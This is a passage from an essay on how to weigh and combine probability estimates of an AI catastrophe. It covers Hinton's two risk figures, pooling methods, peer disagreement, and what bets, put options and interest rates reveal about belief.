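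A large *p* does not remove the problem completely, because the formula multiplies *p* by *r*. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a probability of 16% but can remove at most a billionth of the risk. Acting would lower the probability by less than one in six billion, which would be worth much of her time only if *L* were enormous. Unlike the man in the street, though, she can answer that many people doing the same might achieve something. If 300 million people each handed £100 to the stranger, they would only enrich him, but if 300 million people each made her effort, and their efforts added up, they would remove about 30% of the risk.

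## Acting on an estimate taken partly from other people

A student works through a problem in a maths textbook and gets 3, but the answer at the back is 4. She checks her work and can't find a mistake, yet she decides the answer is probably 4. She can honestly tell a friend that she got 3, though if she had to bet, she should bet on 4. The example comes from *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper on the gap between where people's own reasoning leads them and what they believe once they know what others think.

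Her 3 is an independent impression, the estimate a person reaches from their own reasoning before weighing what others think. Her 4 is an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's judgements into account. Someone who states their impression but acts on their all-things-considered estimate is neither lying nor weak-willed, provided they make clear which estimate they are stating.

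*Independent impression*, an encyclopaedia entry on an effective altruism website, traces the term to 2008, when readers of the blog Overcoming Bias wanted a name for the opinion a person has before factoring in everyone else's. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". The impression can include arguments a person has heard from others, as long as she has judged them for herself. The boundary is not sharp. Robin Hanson asked whether something he had just looked up in an encyclopaedia would count as his own impression.

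Philosophers use this distinction in practice. *Six Roles for Inclination* defends one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. But its author would probably bet on the other answer, because many of the decision theorists the author most respects favour it.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI, one his own and one that takes other people's opinions into account. In a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He added that he doesn't say so, because other people think the risk is lower. He thought a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10% to 20%.

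If he would bet on that lower range, he defers to other people a great deal. Suppose his own figure was 50% and his colleagues' figures averaged 5%. To reach a figure between 10% and 20%, he would have to give his own view between a ninth and a third of the weight, which is a modest share for someone who helped invent the technology.

Nothing he said in the session rules out the less modest possibility that he still thinks the risk is above 50% and gives the lower figure in public because the higher one would sound extreme. In that case the lower figure is only a stated belief, and the higher one may guide his choices. Which figure he believes makes no difference to many decisions, since a precaution with an action threshold of 1% is worth taking whether the risk is 15% or 50%.

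Some of his figures also concern different events. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), published in the same month as the METR session, concerns machines outsmarting people, which they could do without destroying them. QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades, whereas his remark to METR set no date. Part of the gap between his two figures could therefore arise because he was estimating different things.

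The public estimate has changed little since. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still put it at 10% to 20% and quoted him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Combining 50% and 5%

Suppose a woman's independent impression is that a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and a friend who knows just as much puts it at 5%. The simplest way to pool their estimates is to average them:

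(0.50 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275

She could instead average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 5% is odds of 1/19. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is

√(1 × 1/19) ≈ 0.229

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus themselves. That gives 0.229/1.229, or about 19%.

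The results of the two methods differ more when one estimate is extreme. If the friend had said one in a million, the average probability would still be 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give about 0.1%. Once the friend's number is small, making it even smaller barely changes the average probability, but it keeps pulling the geometric mean toward zero, so one very confident person can nearly overrule everyone else.

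Averaging probabilities is right when one of two sources is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose two engineers make incompatible assumptions about a bridge, and one puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50% while the other puts it at one in a billion. A driver who finds them equally credible faces a risk of about 25% and should stay off the bridge. The house owner did the same calculation with a flood model she half trusted. The geometric mean of the odds would give the driver a risk of about one in 30,000, and she might drive across. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average using a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener can't tell which to trust. The simple average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%.

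The geometric mean has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after they learn something new. Suppose the woman and her friend both come across evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by four, which takes her from 50% to 80% and her friend from 5% to about 17%. The average of the new figures is about 49%, but if they had averaged first, at 27.5%, and then updated on the evidence, they would have reached 60%. The geometric mean gives 48% either way.

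The geometric mean of the odds has also done well in practice. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tried several methods on the forecasts of 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions, and it beat the average probability. They did better still by pushing the pooled figure further from 50%. One reason this can help is that each forecaster knows something the others don't, so the group together has grounds for more confidence than any member. The geometric mean also beat the average probability on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy by more than switching between the two averages did. Most of these questions were about the near future, so the results are weak evidence about how to pool estimates of an unprecedented disaster.

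No formula for combining estimates can replace knowing why people gave them. Suppose Ali, Bea and Cem each hold one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and each can see only their own. A friend separately asks Ali and Bea how likely it is that Cem has the king, and both say 50%. The friend can infer that neither of them has the king, so Cem certainly does, but averaging their answers would give 50%.

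### Disagreement between equals

The sums above weighted the woman's estimate and her friend's equally, and philosophers dispute whether she should. David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, argued in 2007 that she often should. In his example, friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that everyone owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. It would be odd for either to conclude from their own answer alone that the other had made a mistake.

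Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, defended a general version of this, the equal-weight view, in the same year. He asks how likely a person would have thought it, before working through the question, that she would be the one who was right if the two of them disagreed. That is how confident she should be afterwards. On a yes-or-no question, let her reliability be *a* and her friend's be *b*, and suppose their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that she is right is

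*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

A woman and her friend independently judge the same question and disagree, and exactly one of them is right. If both are right 90% of the time, the chance that she is right is 50%. If her friend is right only 75% of the time, her chance of being right is 75%, so even a less reliable friend's disagreement should make her less confident.

Elga's main argument is about a judge who favours her own answer over that of an equally good judge. The two watch a long series of close horse races, and whenever they disagree, she gives her own verdict a 70% chance of being right. After 100 disagreements, she would have to conclude that she had probably been right in about 70 of them. Elga thinks it is absurd that this would give her evidence that she was the better judge, when she had never checked a result.

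Thomas Kelly, also at Princeton, replies that the equal-weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it as supporting 70% and the other as supporting 90%. If both move to 80%, they have followed the equal-weight view exactly, but their belief is still unreasonable. Kelly originally argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her view when a peer disagrees. He later accepted that the peer's opinion counts for something, but insisted that it has to be weighed together with the original evidence.

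People who have reasoned badly usually feel just as sure as people who have reasoned well, so telling someone to stand firm if she has judged correctly is little help when she is unsure whether she has. Kelly's defenders can answer that a standard may be correct even though people can't always tell whether they meet it. That seems right about who deserves credit for a belief, but it is less useful to someone deciding how to act. For her, the equal-weight view is the better guide, at least when the other person really is a peer.

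A peer is someone equally likely to be right about the question, and it can be hard to tell who qualifies. Even Christensen doesn't think the diner must compromise with a friend who says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Elga considers two people who disagree about abortion and also about many related moral questions. Neither thinks the other is equally likely to be right, so under the equal-weight view they don't have to compromise. People who disagree about AI are often in the same position. They differ about how fast it will improve, whether anyone could control it and how governments would react. If each may discount the other's estimate because of those differences, neither will ever have to revise their own.

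A track record is a more neutral test, but it has to be a record in the right subject. One writer who relied on such a test was Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. (P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) By multiplying his probabilities for a chain of claims, Robins reached an independent impression of 42.22%. He then looked at superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Their median estimate that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave them 60% of the weight:

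0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Robins limited the weight he gave superforecasters to 60% because they earn their reputations on short-term questions and had given AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal score it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the 80% he had given them a year earlier, his result would be about 9%. Applying the 60% to the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities would make it about 5%. The two decimal places in his title suggest far more precision than his method has.

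Gregory Lewis, a doctor, made a broad case for deference in a 2017 essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He separates "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". In forming the second, he argues, people should give their own view no extra weight for being theirs. If a thousand people are as well placed as he is and most of them disagree with him, he is probably wrong. When experts have looked at a question and agree, an amateur should usually adopt their view. Lewis's position still leaves a role for independent thinking, since an expert consensus is worth following only if the experts have done some.

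Yudkowsky attacked this attitude in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He thought its monetary policy was far too tight and was costing the country enormous sums. A modest person would have assumed that the central bankers knew better. Yudkowsky, who blogged about AI, sided with economists who criticised the bank, and he thinks the results of its 2013 policy change vindicated him. He argues that institutions can keep making an obvious mistake when nobody inside them gains by correcting it, so an outsider who looks at those incentives may have grounds to trust his own judgment over the official view.

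Lewis could accept much of this. Yudkowsky was relying on economists too, and the incentives of central bankers are a legitimate reason to give them less weight. A single success, which Yudkowsky chose to write about after he knew the outcome, also shows little about how often such confidence turns out to be right. But Yudkowsky is right that deference takes judgement, because someone has to decide which experts to trust. A person who reasons too poorly to judge monetary policy may be no better at judging economists.

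Hinton's own career complicates the case for modesty. In *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), the Nobel Prize's interview with him at the Nobel banquet, he talks about being used to being the only person in the room who is right. Other people had told him that neural networks were a ridiculous thing to study. If he had deferred to them in choosing his research, he might have given it up. His success is a selected example, because plenty of scientists who were alone in their views were wrong and did not win Nobel Prizes. Still, a young researcher could agree that a neglected idea has only a 10% chance of working and spend ten years on it, because the reward would be large and almost nobody else is trying. He would use his independent impression to pick the idea and his all-things-considered estimate to judge the odds.

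### Counting one opinion several times

Deference can do harm when people don't mention it. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes two equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses of the same patient. After they compare notes, the modest doctor says she no longer knows, while the stubborn one repeats his original opinion. A patient who hears only their final views will side with the stubborn doctor, although the evidence is evenly balanced. The patient counts the stubborn doctor's opinion twice, because the modest doctor has already taken it into account.

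The error can be large even in a small group. Suppose Ann's independent impression of some risk is 50%, while Ben's and Cara's are both 5%. Their average is 20%. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each averages their own impression with the figures they have already heard and reports the result as their own.

| | Independent impression | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 50% | 50% |
| **Ben** | 5% | (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5% |
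| **Cara** | 5% | (50 + 27.5 + 5)/3 = 27.5% |

A journalist who averages the three reports gets 35%. Ann's opinion makes up two-thirds of that figure, Ben's two-ninths and Cara's one-ninth. The journalist may also be impressed that Ben and Cara agree so closely, though their number is evidence only that both had listened to Ann. If Ann had spoken last, the same three impressions would have produced an average of 10%, because she would have reported 20% and the other two 5% each.

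Each person can fix this by reporting both figures. Ben could say, "I get 5% when I think it through, but Ann knows a lot about this, so I'd plan on 27.5%". The journalist can then average the impressions and see how far each person is deferring. With both figures, readers can also see what has changed when someone revises an estimate. Between 2025 and 2026, Robins raised his overall figure from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because he changed his mind about how much to defer. His independent impression rose only from about 37.5% to 42.22%. A reader who saw only the overall figures might have thought he was responding to alarming news.

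Acting on impressions can also help a group. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes five people who vote on the answers to logic problems. The star player is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, but only 90% if everyone copies the star. With these numbers, one player copying her doesn't change the team's accuracy, but once two players copy her, the three of them form a majority and the other two votes can't affect the result. A player who thinks the star is probably right can therefore still have a reason to vote for her own answer.

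But if the players all fail on the same hard problems, their votes add little and they may as well copy the best player. Impressions about AI can overlap in the same way. Two people who have never deferred to each other may have been persuaded by the same argument in the same book, and averaging their figures counts that argument twice. People who have heard a famous person's estimate may also find it hard to say what they would have thought without it. Reporting both figures removes the double counting caused by deference, but not that caused by shared sources.

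### Epistemic learned helplessness

Sometimes the other side offers an argument instead of a number, and the listener can't find anything wrong with it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described this in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and found him convincing. Then he found a rebuttal convincing, then a reply to the rebuttal, and so on. He concluded that he was bad at telling true arguments from false ones in ancient history, and should stop trying and believe the historians.

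He took the name from psychology, where learned helplessness describes animals that stop trying to escape electric shocks after finding that nothing they do works. In Alexander's version, giving up can be sensible. Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1% chance before she opens a book about it. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that the book will contain a case she can't refute. If it is false, a clever author still has a 60% chance of leaving her without an answer. When she finds that she can't refute the book, her probability should rise to

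(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015

So her estimate rises from 1% to 1.5%. A specialist who fails to find the flaw in only 5% of false theories should go from 1% to about 15% after the same experience. Both can truthfully say that they see no flaw in the argument, but the specialist has learned much more from not finding one.

Declining to act is therefore soundest when a person has a poor record of judging such arguments, when people with a better record have examined this argument and rejected it, and when acting would be drastic. Someone who gives away her savings because of an argument she heard last week and couldn't answer on the spot would have done better not to act on it. Alexander is nonetheless glad that some people never develop the habit of declining, because somebody has to take strange ideas seriously enough to find out which are true.

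The same habit can excuse doing nothing about a danger that experts take seriously. A man who says he can't judge arguments about AI, and so ignores people who predict a disaster, can't consistently accept the arguments of people who say everything will be fine. He has no independent impression worth using, so he has to rely on other people's estimates. If the experts he trusts are divided and their estimates average 5%, he should act on 5%, not zero. That may not be enough to justify giving up his career, but it is about nine times the threshold at which the house owner bought her flood barrier.

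## What conduct can and cannot show about belief

People can state an estimate that they would not act on, so one might judge their beliefs by what they do rather than what they say. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, defends a strict version of this idea in *Is the Pope Atheist?* (2015). He argues that only what a person is willing to risk for a belief shows how much they truly hold it. He calls beliefs that never affect such choices "decorative".

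Taleb's example is Pope John Paul II. After a gunman wounded him in 1981, an ambulance rushed him to the Gemelli clinic in Rome, which had some of the best doctors in Italy. According to Taleb, the drivers never considered taking him to a chapel first, and the head of an atheist sect would have gone to the same clinic just as fast. Taleb concludes that most Christians, himself included, make their most important decisions much as atheists do.

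But a pope who believed every word of the creed would also have gone to the clinic, because, as Taleb himself notes, the Church would regard refusing treatment as voluntary death, which it forbids. Taleb sets aside the fact that popes give up sex and spend much of the day praying, because nobody's life depends on it. Yet lifelong celibacy is a large sacrifice, which suggests that the belief behind it is more than decorative. His rule is also hard to apply to beliefs that nobody ever has occasion to risk anything on, such as H. H. Price's belief that dry land once joined Britain to the Continent.

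### People who distrust the water and drink it

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued from people's conduct that they trust more than they say they do. British opinion polls at the time suggested that the public had lost trust in politicians, scientists, companies and many professions. O'Neill replied that nearly everyone still drank the tap water and ate food from supermarkets. People who told pollsters they didn't trust hospital consultants were cross when their operations were delayed, and those who said they didn't trust the police called them when trouble threatened.

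O'Neill accepts that when people can't opt out, what they do is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. Someone with appendicitis has to see a surgeon, whatever she thinks of surgeons. But O'Neill argues that people often do have a choice. Those who seriously distrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, and some do.

Warnock (2002) is less reassured in *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of O'Neill's books. She thinks people who turn to professionals they only half believe in do so uneasily, and that a society in which everyone did this would eventually become cynical and perhaps ungovernable. On her view, people can keep relying on doctors and lawyers long after they have lost the kind of trust that matters.

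O'Neill's answer also treats trust as something people either have or lack. A woman who thinks there is a small chance that the tap water will make her ill may reasonably decide that bottled water isn't worth the money. She has told the pollster the truth about her doubts, but her estimate of the risk is below her action threshold. O'Neill does report some people acting on their doubts. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, she notes that the British public widely refused to buy genetically modified food, which shoppers could avoid easily.

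By the same reasoning, Afghans who went outside because the BBC said it was safe gave better evidence of trusting the BBC than those who only listened, since those who went out could have stayed at home.

### How much likelier the conduct is

Sayings such as "talk is cheap" don't tell an observer how much a particular action should count. A better test is to ask how likely the action would be if the person held the belief, and how likely it would be if they did not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which the observer multiplies by the odds they started with:

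odds after = odds before × P(conduct | belief) / P(conduct | no belief)

A hypothetical villager says that the dam above his house will probably burst within a few years. An observer thinks it equally likely that he does or doesn't believe this. The villager then sells his house at a loss and moves to higher ground. If 30% of people who believed the dam would probably burst would do the same, but only 2% of people who didn't believe it, then his actions are 15 times as likely if he believes it. The observer should now be about 94% sure that he does.

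A second villager says the same about the dam, then books next summer's holiday as usual. If 80% of believers and 90% of other people would do this, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. The observer's credence that the villager believes what he said then falls only from 50% to 47%.

| Conduct | If she believes it | If she does not | Ratio | Observer's credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
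| **Sells up and moves** | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
| **Books a holiday as usual** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 47% |
| **Stays in the village** | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |

The bottom row uses the same figures as the top one, since 70% of believers and 98% of other people would stay. Moving is strong evidence of belief, but staying is weak evidence against it because most believers would stay too. Staying would be strong evidence against belief only if nearly every believer would move. If 95% of them would, the observer's credence that someone who stayed is a believer should fall to about 5%.

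Many small pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent actions with a ratio of 0.89 each would together lower the observer's credence from 50% to about 24%. But if the villager does all ten because she has always done them, they provide little more evidence than one would.

The test depends on probabilities that the observer usually has to guess. An observer who thought 10% of unworried villagers would move anyway would get a ratio of 3 instead of 15. The test also requires the observer to say exactly which belief is in question. A villager who thinks the dam has a 20% chance of bursting will behave differently from one who puts it at 90%, though both may call it dangerous. For the wounded pope, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because believers and atheists alike would have gone to the clinic.

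Several things can bring the two probabilities closer together:

- The villager may have no effective option. If nobody will buy his house and he can't afford another, he will stay whatever he believes.
- He may have other motives. If 20% of unworried villagers were moving that year because the local factory had closed, and believers were no likelier to move than before, the ratio for moving would fall from 15 to 1.5.
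- He may act from habit, and never ask himself what the state of the dam means for his plans.
- Moving may cost other people too much. He may stay because his mother lives with him and refuses to leave.
- He may suffer from akrasia, and mean to ring the estate agent every Monday without ever doing it.

People can have motives for acting other than belief, which makes their actions weaker evidence of what they believe. The other influences on conduct mostly make inaction weaker evidence of disbelief, so an observer usually learns more when someone takes a step that requires sacrifice than when they don't.

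### Betting on the end of the world

A bet seems to remove many of these problems. Anyone can decline one, and it need not harm anyone else. If a man says that a horse has a 50% chance of winning but turns down a bet at ten to one in his favour, his refusal needs an explanation.

Refusing an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct shows nothing about what a person believes. If a pessimist and an optimist agree that whoever is wrong will pay the other £100, the pessimist can only lose, because nobody will be left to pay her if she is right. She should refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure of extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible should also refuse to take her side of it.

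The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. As Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the pessimist gets money to spend before the end, and repays it with something extra if the end doesn't come. The terms she should accept depend on the risk as she sees it and on the interest rate. Let *p* be her probability that the world ends within *T* years, and *r* the yearly interest rate. A payment of 100 now is fair in exchange for a later payment *X* when

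(1 − *p*) × *X* = 100 × (1 + *r*)^*T*

At 4% interest, 100 grows to about 148 over ten years. If the risk over that period is 20%, dividing by 0.8 gives about 185. Receiving 100 now and repaying 185 later is then fair, which is like borrowing at about 6.35% a year. Someone who saw no risk would consider 148 fair, which is 4% a year. Dismissing the danger therefore changes the fair rate by less than two and a half percentage points compared with giving it a 20% chance.

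Differences in what people pay to borrow can easily be larger than that. A man who owes money on a credit card at 20% should take the 100 and promise to repay 185 even if he thinks AI is harmless, because he can use the money to pay down his debt. A woman who sincerely believes the 20% risk estimate, but can add to her mortgage at 5%, should turn the same bet down, because her bank charges less than the optimist and also won't collect if the world ends. An observer who inferred their beliefs from whether they took the bet would be wrong about both of them.

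The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. He could ask her to set the money aside as security, but then she couldn't spend it before the end, and letting her do that was the reason for paying her first.

Caplan made a bet of this kind in 2017 with Yudkowsky, the writer who described belief as attire. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human purposes has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. If either man dies before then, his heirs inherit his side of the bet.

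Caplan described it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation, since $100 would double in 13 years at that rate. The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from the bet about Yudkowsky's beliefs. If he could otherwise borrow or save at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he gave the end of the world by 2030 a probability above about 35%. At 4% the threshold was about 17%, and at 5.5% it was zero. It is also unclear whether money was his motive, because the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world in existence.

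Caplan's second bet is better evidence. In 2026 he paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date. Because less than four years remained, Colburn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more above inflation. Even if he could otherwise borrow only at 10% above inflation, the terms would be fair to him only if he thought the world had at least a 27% chance of ending by then. Few people who thought AI harmless would accept them. Still, $250 is a small sum, and someone might accept a loss of that size to make a point or to have money for a campaign now.

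Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that pessimists who took their own view seriously obviously would. This applies much more to someone who is 99% sure than to someone who says 20%, who still gives herself an 80% chance of being alive and in debt. If an extra pound matters half as much to someone who spends twice as much, which is a common assumption, a 20% risk over ten years should lead her to plan on spending a fifth less in the tenth year than she otherwise would. She can spend that money earlier without borrowing, perhaps by saving a little less, and her neighbours probably wouldn't notice.

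People can also bet on something that would happen before a catastrophe, or without one, so that whichever side wins can collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak.

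At these odds, MacAskill's side must think the boom is more than 20% likely to expect a profit. If they think a dollar will be worth only half as much to them after the boom, they must think it more than 33% likely. The stakes are large enough that the bet is hard to dismiss as a gesture. But the bet is about growth, so someone who expected AI to make everyone rich and harm nobody could take MacAskill's side, and someone who feared extinction without a boom first could take Moll's. The bet would be evidence about the bettors' fears only if they had also said how likely they thought a catastrophe was with and without such growth.

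### Shorting the market

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University, suggests that pessimists short the stock market instead of betting against an economist. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023), Cowen argued that even if AI was going to end the world, prices would probably fall beforehand, giving pessimists time to profit. He added that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom.

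Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), which lists ten answers he had heard from people who worry about AI. Some asked why they should have to gamble, some said they didn't know when the world would end, and others asked what they would need the money for. Cowen thinks such answers are ways of dismissing the question. In his view, a pessimist who shorts the market is hedging, not gambling, and prices will fall well before doom arrives, once people recognise that it may be coming. He was especially struck that nobody planned to ask an AI how to short the market, although they expected AI to become powerful enough to destroy them.

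In a later version, Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replies to the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers had said that his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone. He argued that shorting would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied that Chivers could keep his shares and also spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, and one that is far "out of the money" costs little because it pays only if the market falls a long way.

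A hypothetical put option shows when Cowen's advice is good. It costs $1 for a year, pays an average of 70 cents from ordinary crashes, and would pay $60 in a crash caused by alarm about AI. To make up the remaining 30 cents, the probability of an AI crash must be above 0.30/60, or 0.5% a year. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending the world within ten years puts the risk at about 2.2% a year. The put is worth buying for her if she expects at least 23% of those catastrophes to begin with a crash that leaves her time to collect the money and use it.

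Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects years of visible disasters before the end has a good reason to buy puts, and Cowen is right that "I don't know when" is a poor excuse for not buying them. That reason disappears if the same person expects a sudden catastrophe, or expects companies to make large profits until the last week. Whether people buy puts may therefore reveal more about how they expect the end to come than about how likely they think it is.

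Many people who fear AI have bet that share prices will rise. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including shares in the chip maker Nvidia and options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this carries some chance of extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. He thinks the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. He also finds it a little embarrassing that their investments look so much like the optimists'.

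Shares in AI companies can serve as insurance against AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden advance that raises total consumption by half but leaves the typical household with a quarter less than before. In his baseline figures, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple just when the household most needs the money. A worker who is afraid of losing her job to AI may therefore want to own shares in AI companies. The shares offer no protection against extinction, and in the model a higher risk of extinction makes them less expensive relative to other shares. AI agents wrote everything except the preface, in which Chen acknowledges errors elsewhere in the paper, but this part of the argument is easy to check by hand.

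Cowen calls such purchases easy bets, because someone who is wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. He says that what people short reveals "your true soul", and he suspects that those who won't buy puts know deep down that AI won't be so bad. But hardly anyone buys these options. If 5% of sincere pessimists and 1% of other people did, the likelihood ratio for not buying would be 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which is almost useless as evidence. Cowen could answer that the people he is criticizing learn new subjects unusually quickly and have heard the advice for years. If half of the sincere ones would have bought by now, the ratio falls to about 0.51, which would lower an observer's credence that a pessimist is sincere from 50% to 34%. To choose between those figures, the observer has to guess how many sincere pessimists also think the puts would pay off in time.

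### What interest rates can reveal

Cowen also treats market prices as a referendum on predictions of doom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already worked out a more careful version of that idea, first in an online post and then in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They look at real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, and their reasoning resembles Caplan's bet on the scale of a whole economy. People who think they may not live to be repaid want more interest before they lend. People who expect to be much richer later would rather spend now than save, so they want more interest too. A standard approximation puts the two together:

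*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *h*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 2, growth at 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 4%. An extinction risk of 2.2% a year would raise it to 6.2%, and so would expecting growth to be 1.1 percentage points higher. High rates therefore would not show whether people expect faster growth or a high risk of extinction, but low rates should count as evidence against both.

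Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. They concluded that either AI able to transform the economy was unlikely to arrive for decades, or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

Markets could stay wrong about extinction more easily than about most things. An investor who spots an undervalued company can buy its shares and collect the dividends even if nobody else agrees with her. If she foresees extinction, she can profit only by borrowing and spending before it happens, or by shorting bonds and hoping others become frightened in time. Lenders limit how much she can borrow, and if she is rich, she may already be able to buy everything she wants. So a few well-informed pessimists might not move interest rates much.

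The argument also assumes that growth makes people want to spend now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, a person who expects AI to produce expensive cures for old age might save more to afford them. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save as a precaution.

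Low interest rates can't show that investors have dismissed AI if expecting it can either raise or lower rates. Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca produce these opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the more wealth a household holds when the technology arrives, the more of the new AI labour it will control. Expecting AI then raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth. In his later model, investors differ from one another, and the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

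*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at its current price and holding it. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

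The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi checked that the pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases, and compared the release dates with those of other economic news. Investors do seem to have reacted to AI, but the simple formula predicts the opposite reaction to both good news about growth and rising fear of extinction.

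Taken at face value, the simple model implies that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. If 30 such changes added up, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. Cutting growth forecasts would be a strange response to better technology, and cutting the chance of an extreme outcome by that much would require a starting estimate of at least 2.9% a year.

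Other explanations for the fall in yields seem more natural. Shareholders may gain from AI while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from it and save more, as in Maresca's later model. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that falling yields mean lower hopes for growth. Andrews and Farboodi credit Kung and his co-authors with another possible explanation, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The pace of AI progress alone would not easily explain that difference.

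Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same falls in yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and answered the question in its own title with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi write that investors may take the possibility seriously. Both versions report that yields fell, but neither can show whether any investor was thinking about extinction.

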